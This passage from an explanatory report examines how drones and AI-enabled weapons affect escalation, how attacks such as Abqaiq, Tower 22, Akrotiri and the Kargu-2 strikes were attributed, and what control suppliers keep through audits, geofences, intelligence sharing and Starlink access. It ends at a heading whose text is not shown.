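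Seven teams is a very small sample, but the pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. If Lin-Greenberg assigned the teams at random, and three of them were going to strike whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew was 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that losing a crew made the teams more willing to strike, though it can't show how large the effect would be for real governments. Lin-Greenberg also checked the findings with a survey experiment, which can include many more people but doesn't let them debate as a team.

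In a similar real case, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large and expensive American surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019, when relations between the two countries were already very tense. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues the incident didn't lead to a wider war because the aircraft had no crew. President Trump first approved strikes on Iran but then called them off, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. His explanation fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but his initial approval of the strikes shows that losing a drone can still bring a country close to using force.

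MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes a comparison in Lin-Greenberg's later book with a 1960 incident in which the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The dispute that followed led to the cancellation of a summit. If the plane had been a drone, the Soviets would have had no prisoner to put on trial. Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", because states can now attack each other's aircraft without killing anyone.

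The loss of a drone may matter even less to a supplier. If Russia shoots down an American-made drone that Ukrainians are flying, the United States loses neither people nor its own equipment. But if the supplier has also sent trainers or operators, a strike that kills them would be closer to losing a crew.

The wargames also tested only how people react to losing a drone, not how they react to being attacked by one. Many supplied weapons are meant to kill people or destroy valuable equipment. A government whose sailors are killed by a drone has little reason to respond more calmly just because the drone was uncrewed.

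### More incidents, but calmer responses

Drones may also cause more incidents in the first place. Lin-Greenberg argues that they make states use force more often but help to limit escalation once a crisis has begun. Both effects have the same cause, which is that no crew is at risk. Whether the overall danger rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

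Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state using crewed aircraft has 10 incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating. It can expect one escalation a year. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent but triple the number of incidents to 30, it can expect 0.6 a year and is safer than before. The state would be worse off only if incidents rose more than fivefold. With 60 incidents, for example, it could expect 1.2 escalations a year. A wargame with seven teams can't provide realistic values for the number of incidents or the chance that each one escalates.

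Lin-Greenberg's argument applies to drones that replace crewed aircraft. The American drone over Iran reasonably fits that description, since the United States could have sent a pilot. By contrast, an armed group such as the Houthis had no comparable air force before Iran armed it, so its drones mostly cause incidents that would not otherwise have happened. Supplying drones to a proxy is therefore more likely to increase the overall danger than supplying them to a state with a modern air force. The exception is when the supplier would otherwise have sent its own pilots, because the drones then keep its people out of the fighting.

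Removing people from the decision to attack could have a different effect from removing them from the aircraft. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system stands behind it, because people have less control. A government can bluff or lose its nerve, but a machine with fixed instructions will follow them. If the adversary believes the threat and backs down, automation has prevented an escalation. If the adversary ignores the threat, or the system reacts to a false alarm, people may be unable to stop the attack.

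A drone that keeps flying after losing its radio link slightly resembles an automated nuclear threat. But its operators haven't used it to threaten anyone in advance, and an adversary may not know that they have lost control. The credibility of automated nuclear threats is therefore weak evidence that conventional autonomous weapons would deter attacks.

### Testing the effect of supply

None of the experiments described here varied who had supplied the weapon or the software, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether supplying them draws larger powers into a war. A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Officials and officers would read about an armed group's drone attack that killed 12 sailors from their country, and the researchers would vary the role of a rival power. In one version, the group built the drone itself. In a second, the rival power had sold it the drone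 a year earlier. In a third, the rival power had also provided the ship's position an hour before the attack.

The participants would then choose a response and, separately, whom to direct it against. If about the same number wanted to retaliate against the rival power in the second version as in the first, selling the drone would have added little risk. If many more wanted to retaliate against it in the third, providing targeting data would be the greater danger. The researchers could divide each group again and tell half that a person had selected the ship and the other half that software had. This would separate the effect of AI from the effect of supply, which evidence from recent wars has not done.

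The experiment would need far more people than a typical wargame. The researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent in the share who would retaliate against the supplier. Three versions of the supply and two of the target selection make six groups, or almost 1,000 people. It would be difficult to find that many officials, so the researchers might also survey the public and check whether the two samples responded in the same way.

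A smaller wargame could then examine the supplier's choices. One team would play the supplier, another the recipient and a third the adversary. The recipient's drone would hit the wrong ship, and the organisers would tell only the recipient that its software had misidentified the target. They would record whether the recipient told its supplier, how long the supplier took to find out what had happened, and whom the adversary attacked in the meantime. Language models could play the same game hundreds of times to help researchers choose which versions to run with people. Payne says researchers should also study crises with several parties and alliances, and that some of this work has already begun.

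## Who was behind an attack, and how soon can anyone know?

Researchers can tell participants in an experiment who supplied a drone, but a government that has just lost 12 sailors has to work it out from debris, radar tracks and intelligence reports, often while its allies and newspapers are already naming a culprit. Most of the evidence below comes from United Nations investigations, American court documents, and official statements and press reports about real attacks. The probabilities in the worked example are invented.

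### Four findings

Attribution means establishing who made the weapon, who launched it, who ordered the attack and who enabled it, and these may be four different parties. For example, an armed group might launch a drone designed by a foreign state, on the orders of a commander in a neighbouring country, at a ship located by another government's satellite. Separate legal tests determine whether any of them is responsible under the law.

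| Finding | Useful evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Wreckage, serial numbers, software code | Makers buy parts in many countries and copy one another's designs |
| Who launched it | Range, flight path, radio signals between drone and pilot | The drone may take an indirect route or send no signals |
| Who ordered it | Intercepted messages, captured documents, witnesses | Commanders may give orders in person or weeks ahead, and software may choose the target |
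| Who enabled it | Server logs, satellite imaging records, software versions | Data leave no debris, and the provider holds the records |

Onboard autonomy mainly affects the middle two rows. A drone without a control link leaves no operator's signal to trace. If its software also picks the target, even a complete record of the orders may not explain why it hit one ship and not another.

### What parts can prove

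Tracing components through serial numbers and shipping papers is slow. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020), from the UN panel that monitors the Security Council's arms embargo on the Houthis, gives several examples. In one, the Saudi-led coalition seized rifles, grenade launchers and 45 optical sights in the port of Aden in December 2018. The serial numbers on the sights matched kits that had left Belarus for Tehran in 2016, with a certificate naming Iran's defence ministry as the end user. Records are rarely this good, yet Iran replied that its own military units were still using the sights with those numbers.

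Drone parts usually pass through more intermediaries. Coalition forces found almost three tonnes of them in northern Yemen, including engines and propellers. The panel used the shipping labels to trace the parts to a company in Hong Kong, and from there to a buyer with an address in Muscat, Oman. Oman did not answer when the panel asked who had collected the cargo at Muscat airport. An engine from another Houthi drone had travelled from Germany through Greece and Turkey to a logistics company in Tehran. Such parts don't legally count as weapons, so manufacturers and customs officers usually don't know where they will end up.

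The panel had sent 143 letters to governments, companies and individuals by the end of 2019, and four weeks later it was still waiting for 57 replies. Even when everyone replies, the answers identify a seller and a buyer, not the commander who chose the target. American companies made more than half of the processors that CSIS examined from Russian drones, but that isn't evidence that the US government ordered the attacks.

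### How much each piece of evidence is worth

Suppose a drone has killed the 12 sailors. Before anyone examines the debris, intelligence officers give a probability of 0.3 that the supplier ordered the attack, 0.6 that the recipient acted alone, and 0.1 that a third party used a bought or captured drone. Statisticians call these starting probabilities priors.

Divers then recover wreckage of the supplier's make. The officers have to ask how likely this find would be under each explanation. It would be 0.9 likely if the supplier had ordered the attack, but also 0.9 likely if the recipient had acted alone, since the recipient flies the same drones. For a third party they put it at 0.5. Bayes' theorem combines these numbers by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total:

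P(supplier ordered it | wreckage) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.86 ≈ 0.31

The most visually striking evidence has changed the probability by about one percentage point. Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

The officers then obtain a recording of a radio message in which one of the supplier's officers seems to tell the drone's crew to attack the ship. They estimate the probability of obtaining such a recording at 0.6 if the supplier ordered the attack, 0.1 if the recipient acted alone (they might have misheard the message, for instance), and 0.05 if a third party was responsible.

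| | Supplier ordered it | Recipient acted alone | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After the wreckage | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| After the recording | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Now suppose the drone was autonomous and the crew loaded a description of the target before take-off. Nobody needed to radio an instruction during the flight, so there is nothing to record, and the probability stays at 0.31.

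This also hurts an innocent supplier. If the drone were piloted, hearing no order would give the officers some evidence of the supplier's innocence. On the same figures, the probability of hearing no order would be 0.4 if the supplier had ordered the attack and 0.9 if the recipient had acted alone, so hearing none would reduce the probability of the supplier's guilt from 0.31 to 0.17. Silence from an autonomous drone doesn't help clear anyone. Autonomy doesn't remove every trace of an order, though, because somebody still has to decide to launch and may discuss it by telephone beforehand.

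The recording could also be a fake. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by researchers who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that an attacker could use AI to produce disinformation that hides its role. It argues that deterrence depends on aggressors expecting to get caught. A recipient that wants to draw its supplier into the war would have a motive to fabricate such a recording. To allow for this, the officers might raise their estimate of the chance that the recording would appear if the recipient had acted alone. If they raise it from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability that the supplier gave the order drops from 0.74 to about 0.5.

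### How long attribution took in four cases

None of the four attacks in the table is known to have involved AI. But the drones and cruise missiles in three of them were types that generally fly to coordinates loaded before launch, so investigators already had to work without an operator's signal.

| Attack | First public blame | Firmer findings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia, 14 September 2019 | Same day: the United States blames Iran | 3½ months: UN experts doubt that the Houthis launched it. 9 months: the UN Secretary-General reports that the weapons were of Iranian origin | 6 days: American troops for the region and sanctions on Iran, but no air strikes |
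| Przewodów, Poland, 15 November 2022 | Within hours: an anonymous American official blames Russia | About 1 day: Poland and NATO say it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile | Same night: Poland puts some units on higher readiness |
| Tower 22, Jordan, 28 January 2024 | Same day: the United States blames Iran-backed militants | 3 days: the White House names an Iraqi umbrella group. More than 10 months: prosecutors name the maker of the navigation unit | 5 days: American air strikes in Iraq and Syria |
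| RAF Akrotiri, Cyprus, 1 March 2026 | Within a day: Britain blames Iran and its allies, and Cypriot officials suspect Hezbollah | 3 days: Britain rules out a launch from Iran. About a week: Lebanon names Hezbollah | Within 3 days: British and Greek reinforcements for the island's defences |

In every case, governments assigned blame on the first day, but the most thorough technical findings took months. The United States responded with troops or force in two cases, both times in under a week. Leaders therefore acted on intelligence and their existing beliefs about the attacker, long before outsiders could check either.

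The missile that fell on the Polish village of Przewodów shows why a weapon's maker should not be assumed to be the attacker. It killed two people a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border during a large Russian bombardment of Ukraine. That evening the Associated Press, citing one unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into NATO territory. Around midnight Poland's foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made, which seemed to confirm the report. But Ukraine also defends itself with missiles of the Soviet-designed S-300 system, so the make could not show whether the missile came from a Russian attack or from Ukraine's defence against one. The flight path was more useful. President Joe Biden said within hours that it made a launch from Russia unlikely, and by the next afternoon Polish and NATO leaders thought a Ukrainian interceptor had probably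 gone astray. Ukraine's president disputed this, but the Associated Press withdrew its report.

Many news outlets had repeated the first report, which made it look better supported than it was. In the invented example, the officers would make this mistake if a second agency passed on the same recording and they counted it as new evidence. Their estimate of the probability that the supplier is guilty would rise from 0.74 to 0.95, even though the second copy adds no information.

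### When the maker is clear but the launcher isn't

Drones and cruise missiles hit the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq, one of the most important in the world, and the oilfield at Khurais. The Houthis quickly claimed the attack. The United States, Saudi Arabia and European powers rejected the claim and blamed Iran, which denied involvement, according to Daily Sabah (2020).

Debris could not show who had attacked Abqaiq, because the Houthis had used the same kinds of weapon before. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had examined pieces of the same type of cruise missile after attacks on the Saudi airport at Abha, and thought other attacks with these weapons had probably come from Yemen. For Abqaiq, however, the panel estimated that the weapons could not have flown far enough from Houthi territory. They had also come from roughly the north, whereas Yemen is to the south, according to The New Arab's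 *UN finds Yemen’s Houthis did not carry out Saudi Aramco attack*. An AI-enabled drone could fly a roundabout route to disguise its direction, but this would use more fuel, so investigators could rule out more launch sites as too far away.

The panel concluded that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible" but, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*, did not assign blame. The American government went further in a statement of 13 February 2020, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020), saying that the panel had confirmed the Houthis could not have launched the attack and that this reinforced the conclusion that Iran was responsible. The inference was reasonable, given how few others had such weapons and a launch site to the north, but it combined the panel's finding with evidence the panel had not assessed.

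A separate UN investigation examined who made the weapons. In June 2020 the Secretary-General reported that they were "of Iranian origin", including parts made in Iran or exported there, according to another article in Daily Sabah (2020). Investigators had compared the debris with weapons that the US Navy had seized off Yemen. Iran rejected the findings, saying that the UN lacked the expertise for such work, as Gulf Business reported. It also complained that the investigators had relied on American seizures. This objection doesn't refute the comparison, but it shows why a government involved in the dispute shouldn't be the only one holding the evidence.

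### When nobody can prove who gave the order

The drone that hit Tower 22, an American base in northern Jordan, killed three soldiers and injured more than 40 others. Biden blamed Iran-backed militants that day, and on 31 January 2024 the White House named the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an umbrella group of militias. Neither Biden nor the White House said in those statements that Tehran had ordered the attack. Biden said he held Iran responsible in the sense that it supplied the weapons. The American strikes on 2 February hit militias and Iranian forces in Iraq and Syria, but not Iran itself.

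Investigators established much more about the hardware. According to the US Department of Justice (2024), Mohammad Abedini's Iranian company made Sepehr navigation units and sold them to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The department also said that analysts had identified the drone from Tower 22 as an Iranian Shahed and found one of these units in it. Iran Watch's *U.S. Disrupts Iranian Procurement Scheme Tied to Drone Attacks* shows the recovered unit beside one the company had displayed.

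Prosecutors also allege that about 99 per cent of the company's Sepehr sales in 2021 and 2022 went to the IRGC's aerospace force, according to Iran Watch's *United States Seeks Civil Forfeiture of Cryptocurrency*. If the unit came from those sales, it almost certainly passed through the IRGC. But the IRGC arms militias across the region, so this is strong evidence that it supplied the unit but weak evidence that anyone in Tehran chose the base or the night of the attack.

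A drone hit a hangar at Akrotiri, the British air base in Cyprus, shortly after midnight local time on 2 March 2026, causing little damage. Mediafax's *Cipru anunță că drona care a lovit o bază aeriană britanică* reports that a few hours earlier the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had allowed the United States to use British bases for strikes on Iranian missile sites. A Cypriot official said the drone had come from Beirut. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, immediately described the attack as part of a campaign by Iran and its allies, but the defence ministry announced on 4 March that the drone had not come from Iran, according to Libertatea's *Răsturnare de situație în cazul dronei care a lovit baza britanică* (2026).

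The debris complicated attribution because it reportedly contained a Russian-made Kometa-B navigation unit, according to Ivanyshyn in *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*. An Iranian-designed drone with a Russian part had apparently flown from Lebanon to a British base in Cyprus. Russia and Iran exchange drone technology, so the part could have reached the drone without anyone in Moscow knowing where it would go.

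Nobody claimed the attack. Suspicion fell on Hezbollah, whose leader had threatened Cyprus in 2024, and on 8 March Lebanon's foreign minister named the group as responsible. But the attackers may have been Iranian officers working in Lebanon, as Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* (2026) points out. On 6 March Israel said it had bombed a Beirut headquarters of the IRGC's aerospace force, which runs the Shahed programme. Israel was at war with both suspects, so its statement needs independent support. If it is true, the finding that the drone came from Lebanon would not show whether a Lebanese or an Iranian commander sent it.

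Sometimes investigators don't even have debris. In November 2026 American forces used counter-drone equipment against about six drones over RAF Lakenheath, a base in eastern England, and nobody recovered any of them. Unnamed sources said officials suspected a link to Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (2026). Without wreckage, a suspicion like this has to be based on sensor records, other intelligence and assumptions about motive.

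### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In Libya the weapon's maker was known, but nobody could establish whether a person or software had chosen the targets. In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli launched an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Its weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without any "data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

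The panel did not say that a machine had chosen to kill a person for the first time, though news outlets around the world took its words that way. Programming a weapon so that it can attack without a link doesn't show that it did so on a particular day. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Rešlová's ICRC teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article by the journalist James Vincent that corrected many of the headlines. Vincent himself seems to have misread "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's troops, when in the panel's text it refers to their air-defence systems.

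Two experts whom Vincent interviewed disagreed about what the panel had implied. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones, thought the wording heavily implied that AI had identified the targets, and STM advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. Long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which made it hard to link any casualty to one weapon. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, later denied that the drone could strike autonomously. The denial and the advertising may both be accurate, because recognition software can help a pilot who makes the final choice.

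More wreckage would probably not have helped. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Investigators would have needed the drone's settings and logs, or a recording of the radio spectrum showing whether a pilot was transmitting. Haftar's forces were best placed to make such a recording, but they were usually retreating in disarray. Turkey did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies in detail. Wehrey and Bonney (2025) write in *The Middle East’s AI Warfare Laboratory* that, after years of debate, experts doubted the strike had happened without human input.

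Turkey had sent military advisers, air-defence ships and its own signals-intelligence operators, so its role in enabling the offensive was clear, but who was responsible for individual strikes was not. That uncertainty could have mattered well beyond Libya, because Russian private military personnel were operating there on Haftar's side. If a Kargu-2 had killed some of them, Moscow would have wanted to know whether a Turkish officer, a Libyan crew or software had selected them as targets, and the governments that could have answered would have had a strong incentive to blame the software.

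### Records that AI systems leave behind

AI can also help investigators, because software stores information that an artillery shell does not. Ukrainian officials said they could read the list of permitted targets on the module from the drone that missed the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Such a list resembles a written order. The ground photographs a drone carries for navigation could show its intended route, and its software version could show that it received an update long after the supplier claims to have stopped helping. If the recipient uses a hosted service, the provider may know which account requested a ship's coordinates and when.

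These advantages are inferred from how the systems work, and no public investigation seems to have used a vendor's logs to prove who ordered an attack. Developers can encrypt the memory or make it erase itself. Access also depends on politics. Saudi Arabia was the victim at Abqaiq and wanted the world to blame Iran, but the UN panel on Yemen complained that, despite numerous requests to the Saudis, it could not inspect items it needed, such as flight recorders and guidance systems. A supplier might be even less willing to share its logs, because they could clear it of one accusation but confirm another. If they show that the recipient asked for the ship's position at 2.10 p.m. and got it at 2.12, they support the supplier's claim that it didn't choose the target, but also prove that it provided the coordinates.

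Because these systems depend on updates from their supplier, the supplier is easier to identify than the person who ordered the attack. An adversary that punishes anyone who helped might consider the supplier's identity enough, but one that wants to punish only whoever ordered the attack would still need an intercepted message or a witness.

### Acting early or waiting

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose it considers retaliating against an innocent supplier three times as bad as failing to retaliate against a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, retaliation is the better choice only when

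p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3, which means p > 0.75

The 0.74 in the invented example is just below the threshold. Sending more air defences to a threatened base requires less certainty, because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If an unnecessary deployment is only a tenth as bad as leaving the base exposed, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Britain and Greece could therefore sensibly reinforce Cyprus within days, while it was still uncertain who had attacked. Ada Derana's *Drone that struck military airbase in Cyprus was not launched from Iran* (2026) reports that Britain was preparing to send helicopters to protect the base while ruling out Iran as the launch site.

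Waiting also has risks. More attacks may follow, and a government that does nothing for weeks may appear to accept them. Evidence can get worse if people move the debris or memories fade, which is why the UN panel on Yemen wanted to inspect captured weapons as soon as possible. Waiting helps most when decisive evidence is expected soon. At Przewodów, the likely explanation changed within a day from a Russian attack on NATO to a stray defensive missile. A government that expects no such evidence, because the weapon was autonomous and the supplier won't open its records, gains less from waiting a day and may be more tempted to act on its first suspicion.

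The attacked state may also be tempted to let the matter rest. After the attack on Abqaiq, the Houthis claimed responsibility and Iran denied involvement, which gave Washington and Riyadh a way to avoid a war without openly excusing Iran. The fighting that followed was less intense than many had feared. The Houthis offered Saudi Arabia a ceasefire that month, and the UN panel found that their long-range attacks on the kingdom then abated. Other pressures may explain this restraint better than uncertainty about who was responsible. After the attack on Akrotiri, Lebanon's foreign minister said he hoped Cyprus would not confuse his state with a group acting outside its control. By disowning Hezbollah, he gave Cyprus a reason not to treat Lebanon as an enemy.

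Deniability can encourage attacks too. Wehrey and Bonney list it, with precision and speed, among the reasons AI may suit the region's proxy wars. A supplier that expects to escape blame may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and its opponent can use uncertainty about who was responsible to accuse whomever it already wanted to fight. Deniability therefore does the most harm before an attack and is most helpful afterward, when both governments want to stop.

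Late proof of who was behind an attack tends to lead to prosecutions rather than air strikes. American prosecutors charged Abedini in December 2024, more than ten months after the retaliatory strikes for the Tower 22 attack. Italian police arrested him at the request of the United States, but Italy released him the following month, four days after Iran freed an imprisoned Italian journalist.

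## Who controls an AI system after it has been handed over?

Prosecuting the maker of a drone part ten months after an attack doesn't stop the next attack. If an adversary blames a supplier on the first day, the supplier may want to restrain the recipient that same day. Whether it can do so depends on what it still controls after handing over the weapon or software. The table lists seven kinds of end-use control with rough times, some of which are inferred from how the systems work.

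| Means of control | How soon it takes effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and bans on passing a weapon on | Weeks or months | The recipient breaks its promise, or the enemy captures the weapon |
| Inspection of stocks | Months | Inspectors can't reach the front, and they count weapons rather than watch their use |
| Approval of targets or ranges | Before each strike | The recipient finds its own targets |
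| Geographic limits in software | At once, if installed before delivery | Users change the software, or jamming hides the drone's position |
| Withheld updates and repairs | Weeks or months | The old version still works for a while |
| Withdrawal of data or connectivity | Minutes to days | The weapon works offline, or the recipient finds another provider |
| Remote disabling | Minutes, if the weapon is connected | The weapon has no link, or the recipient removes the switch |

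The evidence on inspection comes from American government audits. The evidence on withdrawn data and connections comes mostly from press reports, many relying on unnamed officers, and from people with a stake in the dispute. AI was rarely the main issue in these cases, but many AI-enabled weapons need the same coordinates and connections.

### Promises and inventories

Recipients of American weapons must get the State Department's written consent before transferring them, disposing of them or changing their use, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). A supplier can punish a violation by refusing further deliveries, but the recipient still has the weapons it already received.

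American staff are supposed to check the most sensitive items by recording each serial number within 90 days and then once a year. In Ukraine these items include Stinger and Javelin missiles and the Switchblade, a small attack drone. The first audit, by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024), found that in June 2023 the checks were overdue for weapons worth $1.005 billion out of $1.699 billion, or 59 per cent. By May 2024 the total had grown to $2.61 billion, but checks were overdue for only 12 per cent of the items, worth $200 million, or about 8 per cent of the total value.

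Much of the improvement came from better records. Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly lists, and American staff took weapons off the overdue list if Ukraine reported them fired, lost or destroyed. The checks therefore relied heavily on Ukraine's reports, which were sometimes wrong. Ukraine had reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, but later listed them as still in its possession. The auditors were more worried about weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American consent, because the database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of them.

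An overdue check doesn't mean that someone stole the weapon, and Reuters pointed out that the first audit had not examined whether anyone had diverted weapons. The most recent information comes from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), which covers April to June 2026 and reports that the US military had found no credible evidence of diversion or misuse.

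But the American rules don't count capture in battle as diversion. For an AI-enabled weapon, capture may matter as much as theft, because the enemy can study the parts and software, as Russian specialists did with the Bumblebee. Serial numbers also do little to control software. A recipient could copy a drone's recognition network and put the drone back in its crate, where an inspector would find the right serial number. Inspectors could compare hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the files they are calculated from. This would reveal a modified network, but not a copy on another computer.

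### Permission to fire

A supplier can modify a weapon or set rules to limit where the recipient fires it. In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing American officials, that the United States had altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles into Russia. The United States later supplied ATACMS, a long-range missile that can fly up to 300 kilometres, but did not let Ukraine fire it at targets inside Russia until November 2024.

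An alteration to the launcher works even if the recipient wants to break the rule, whereas a political restriction depends on the recipient's fear of losing future supplies. But a political restriction is easier to change. Washington could relax it as the war developed, and had already done so in May 2024 for other American weapons near the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv.

Drone software can also include a geofence, a stored boundary that the drone is programmed not to cross. A geofence applies in every crisis without any action by the supplier, but it works only if the drone knows where it is. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the drone will do if a jammer blocks the satellite signal. A drone that turns back whenever it is unsure of its position would be useless near Russian jammers, but one that continues might cross the boundary. Navigation by camera and stored photographs reduces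 this problem. However, a recipient with good programmers may be able to delete the boundary or replace the navigation program.

Withholding updates takes longer to have an effect, because the old software keeps working until the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, which could take weeks. Withholding repairs to complex weapons also works slowly. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reports that Ukraine still relied on foreign workshops for major repairs to HIMARS and to Patriot air-defence systems. Between April and June 2026, American and partner support returned 108 pieces of equipment to full working order, including 11 HIMARS and 7 Patriot platforms. If this support ended, Ukraine would lose systems gradually as they broke down, too late to influence a crisis that lasts three days.

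### The intelligence pause of March 2025

Suppliers can withdraw data much more quickly. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House, according to *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025). CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause. A Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024, said he received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on 3 March, according to the Daily Herald. Another officer said that coordinates for HIMARS had also stopped.

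Washington suspended arms deliveries in the same week. Experts thought Ukraine could withstand the loss of weapons for at least a few months, but the loss of intelligence immediately made it harder to track and hit Russian forces, according to AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025).

The Kyiv Independent reports that the HIMARS launchers still worked and that Ukrainian troops used their own drones to find targets for them. France helped, but with far more limited means. Deep strikes were affected more. Oleksii Teplukhin, who runs the Ukrainian AI company Griselda, said that attacking an oil depot takes more detailed intelligence than its location. A recipient may have a missile and a guidance program but not know which of the depot's tanks are full.

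The pause also affected defence. A Ukrainian government source told Time magazine that Ukraine could no longer detect approaching Russian aircraft, which made it harder to warn soldiers and civilians, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US intelligence-sharing ban will harm Ukraine's battlefield efforts and home front defence* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025) reported that the Institute for the Study of War expected Russian pilots to fly closer to the front and drop more glide bombs if Ukraine could no longer hit Russian air defences with American missiles.

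It is harder to say how much ground Ukraine lost because of the pause. Ukraine lost substantial territory in Kursk that week, and Kasapoğlu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, wrote that the American decision appeared to have impeded its forces. Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told Time that the decision had helped the Russian advance. But Russian troops had already been attacking the supply road into Kursk for weeks, and Ukraine would probably have lost some of the territory anyway.

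On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed sharing intelligence and delivering arms. Russia did not agree to the same terms. The pause in American support is good evidence that a supplier can change a dependent recipient's position within about a week. It is weaker evidence that withdrawing data can prevent escalation, because the United States used it to push for negotiations rather than to stop a particular attack. Withdrawing data could also push a country towards desperate measures if it can no longer see approaching bombers.

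### Starlink as an off switch

A communications provider can act even faster than an intelligence agency, and it can restrict service by place, speed or user. SpaceX has done all three with Starlink. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that in late September 2022, as Ukrainian forces advanced in the south, Elon Musk ordered SpaceX staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. The staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result.

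People near the front remembered the outage lasting anywhere from several hours to several days. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and Kherson, so the outage delayed its advance without preventing it. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Some senior American officials shared this fear, but the Pentagon could tell worried Ukrainian officials little about what had caused the outage. If the account is correct, a company tried to prevent escalation in the middle of a battle, apparently without telling the US government, which was arming Ukraine.

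In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to Starlink at Ukraine's request. Russia had obtained terminals through third countries and begun fitting them to attack drones, which could then hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Kolomychenko (2026) in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*. SpaceX first disconnected terminals moving faster than about 90 kilometres an hour, a speed that drones often exceed, so soldiers on foot were unaffected. It then switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a battlefield software system, and civilians used public service centres and an official website, according to The Insider.

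Soldiers disagreed about how much the Starlink cutoff weakened Russian forces. A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News (*Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, 2026) that the Russians had lost half of their capacity to attack, but other soldiers noticed little change or suspected that the weather and troop rotations were responsible. Russian units went back to radios and cables and tried to pay Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Ukrainian activists posed as helpers who could restore access and identified 2,425 terminals. Ukrainian forces attacked many of those near the front.

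Kolomychenko expected the Starlink cut-off to inconvenience Russian command rather than collapse it. A Ukrainian drone commander predicted that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. American military intelligence judged that Russian forces had largely restored their command and control by the end of June, five months after the cut-off. This suggests that a large army can adapt to a cut-off within months, though it doesn't mean Russian forces had replaced Starlink on drones.

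### The speed limits of autumn 2026

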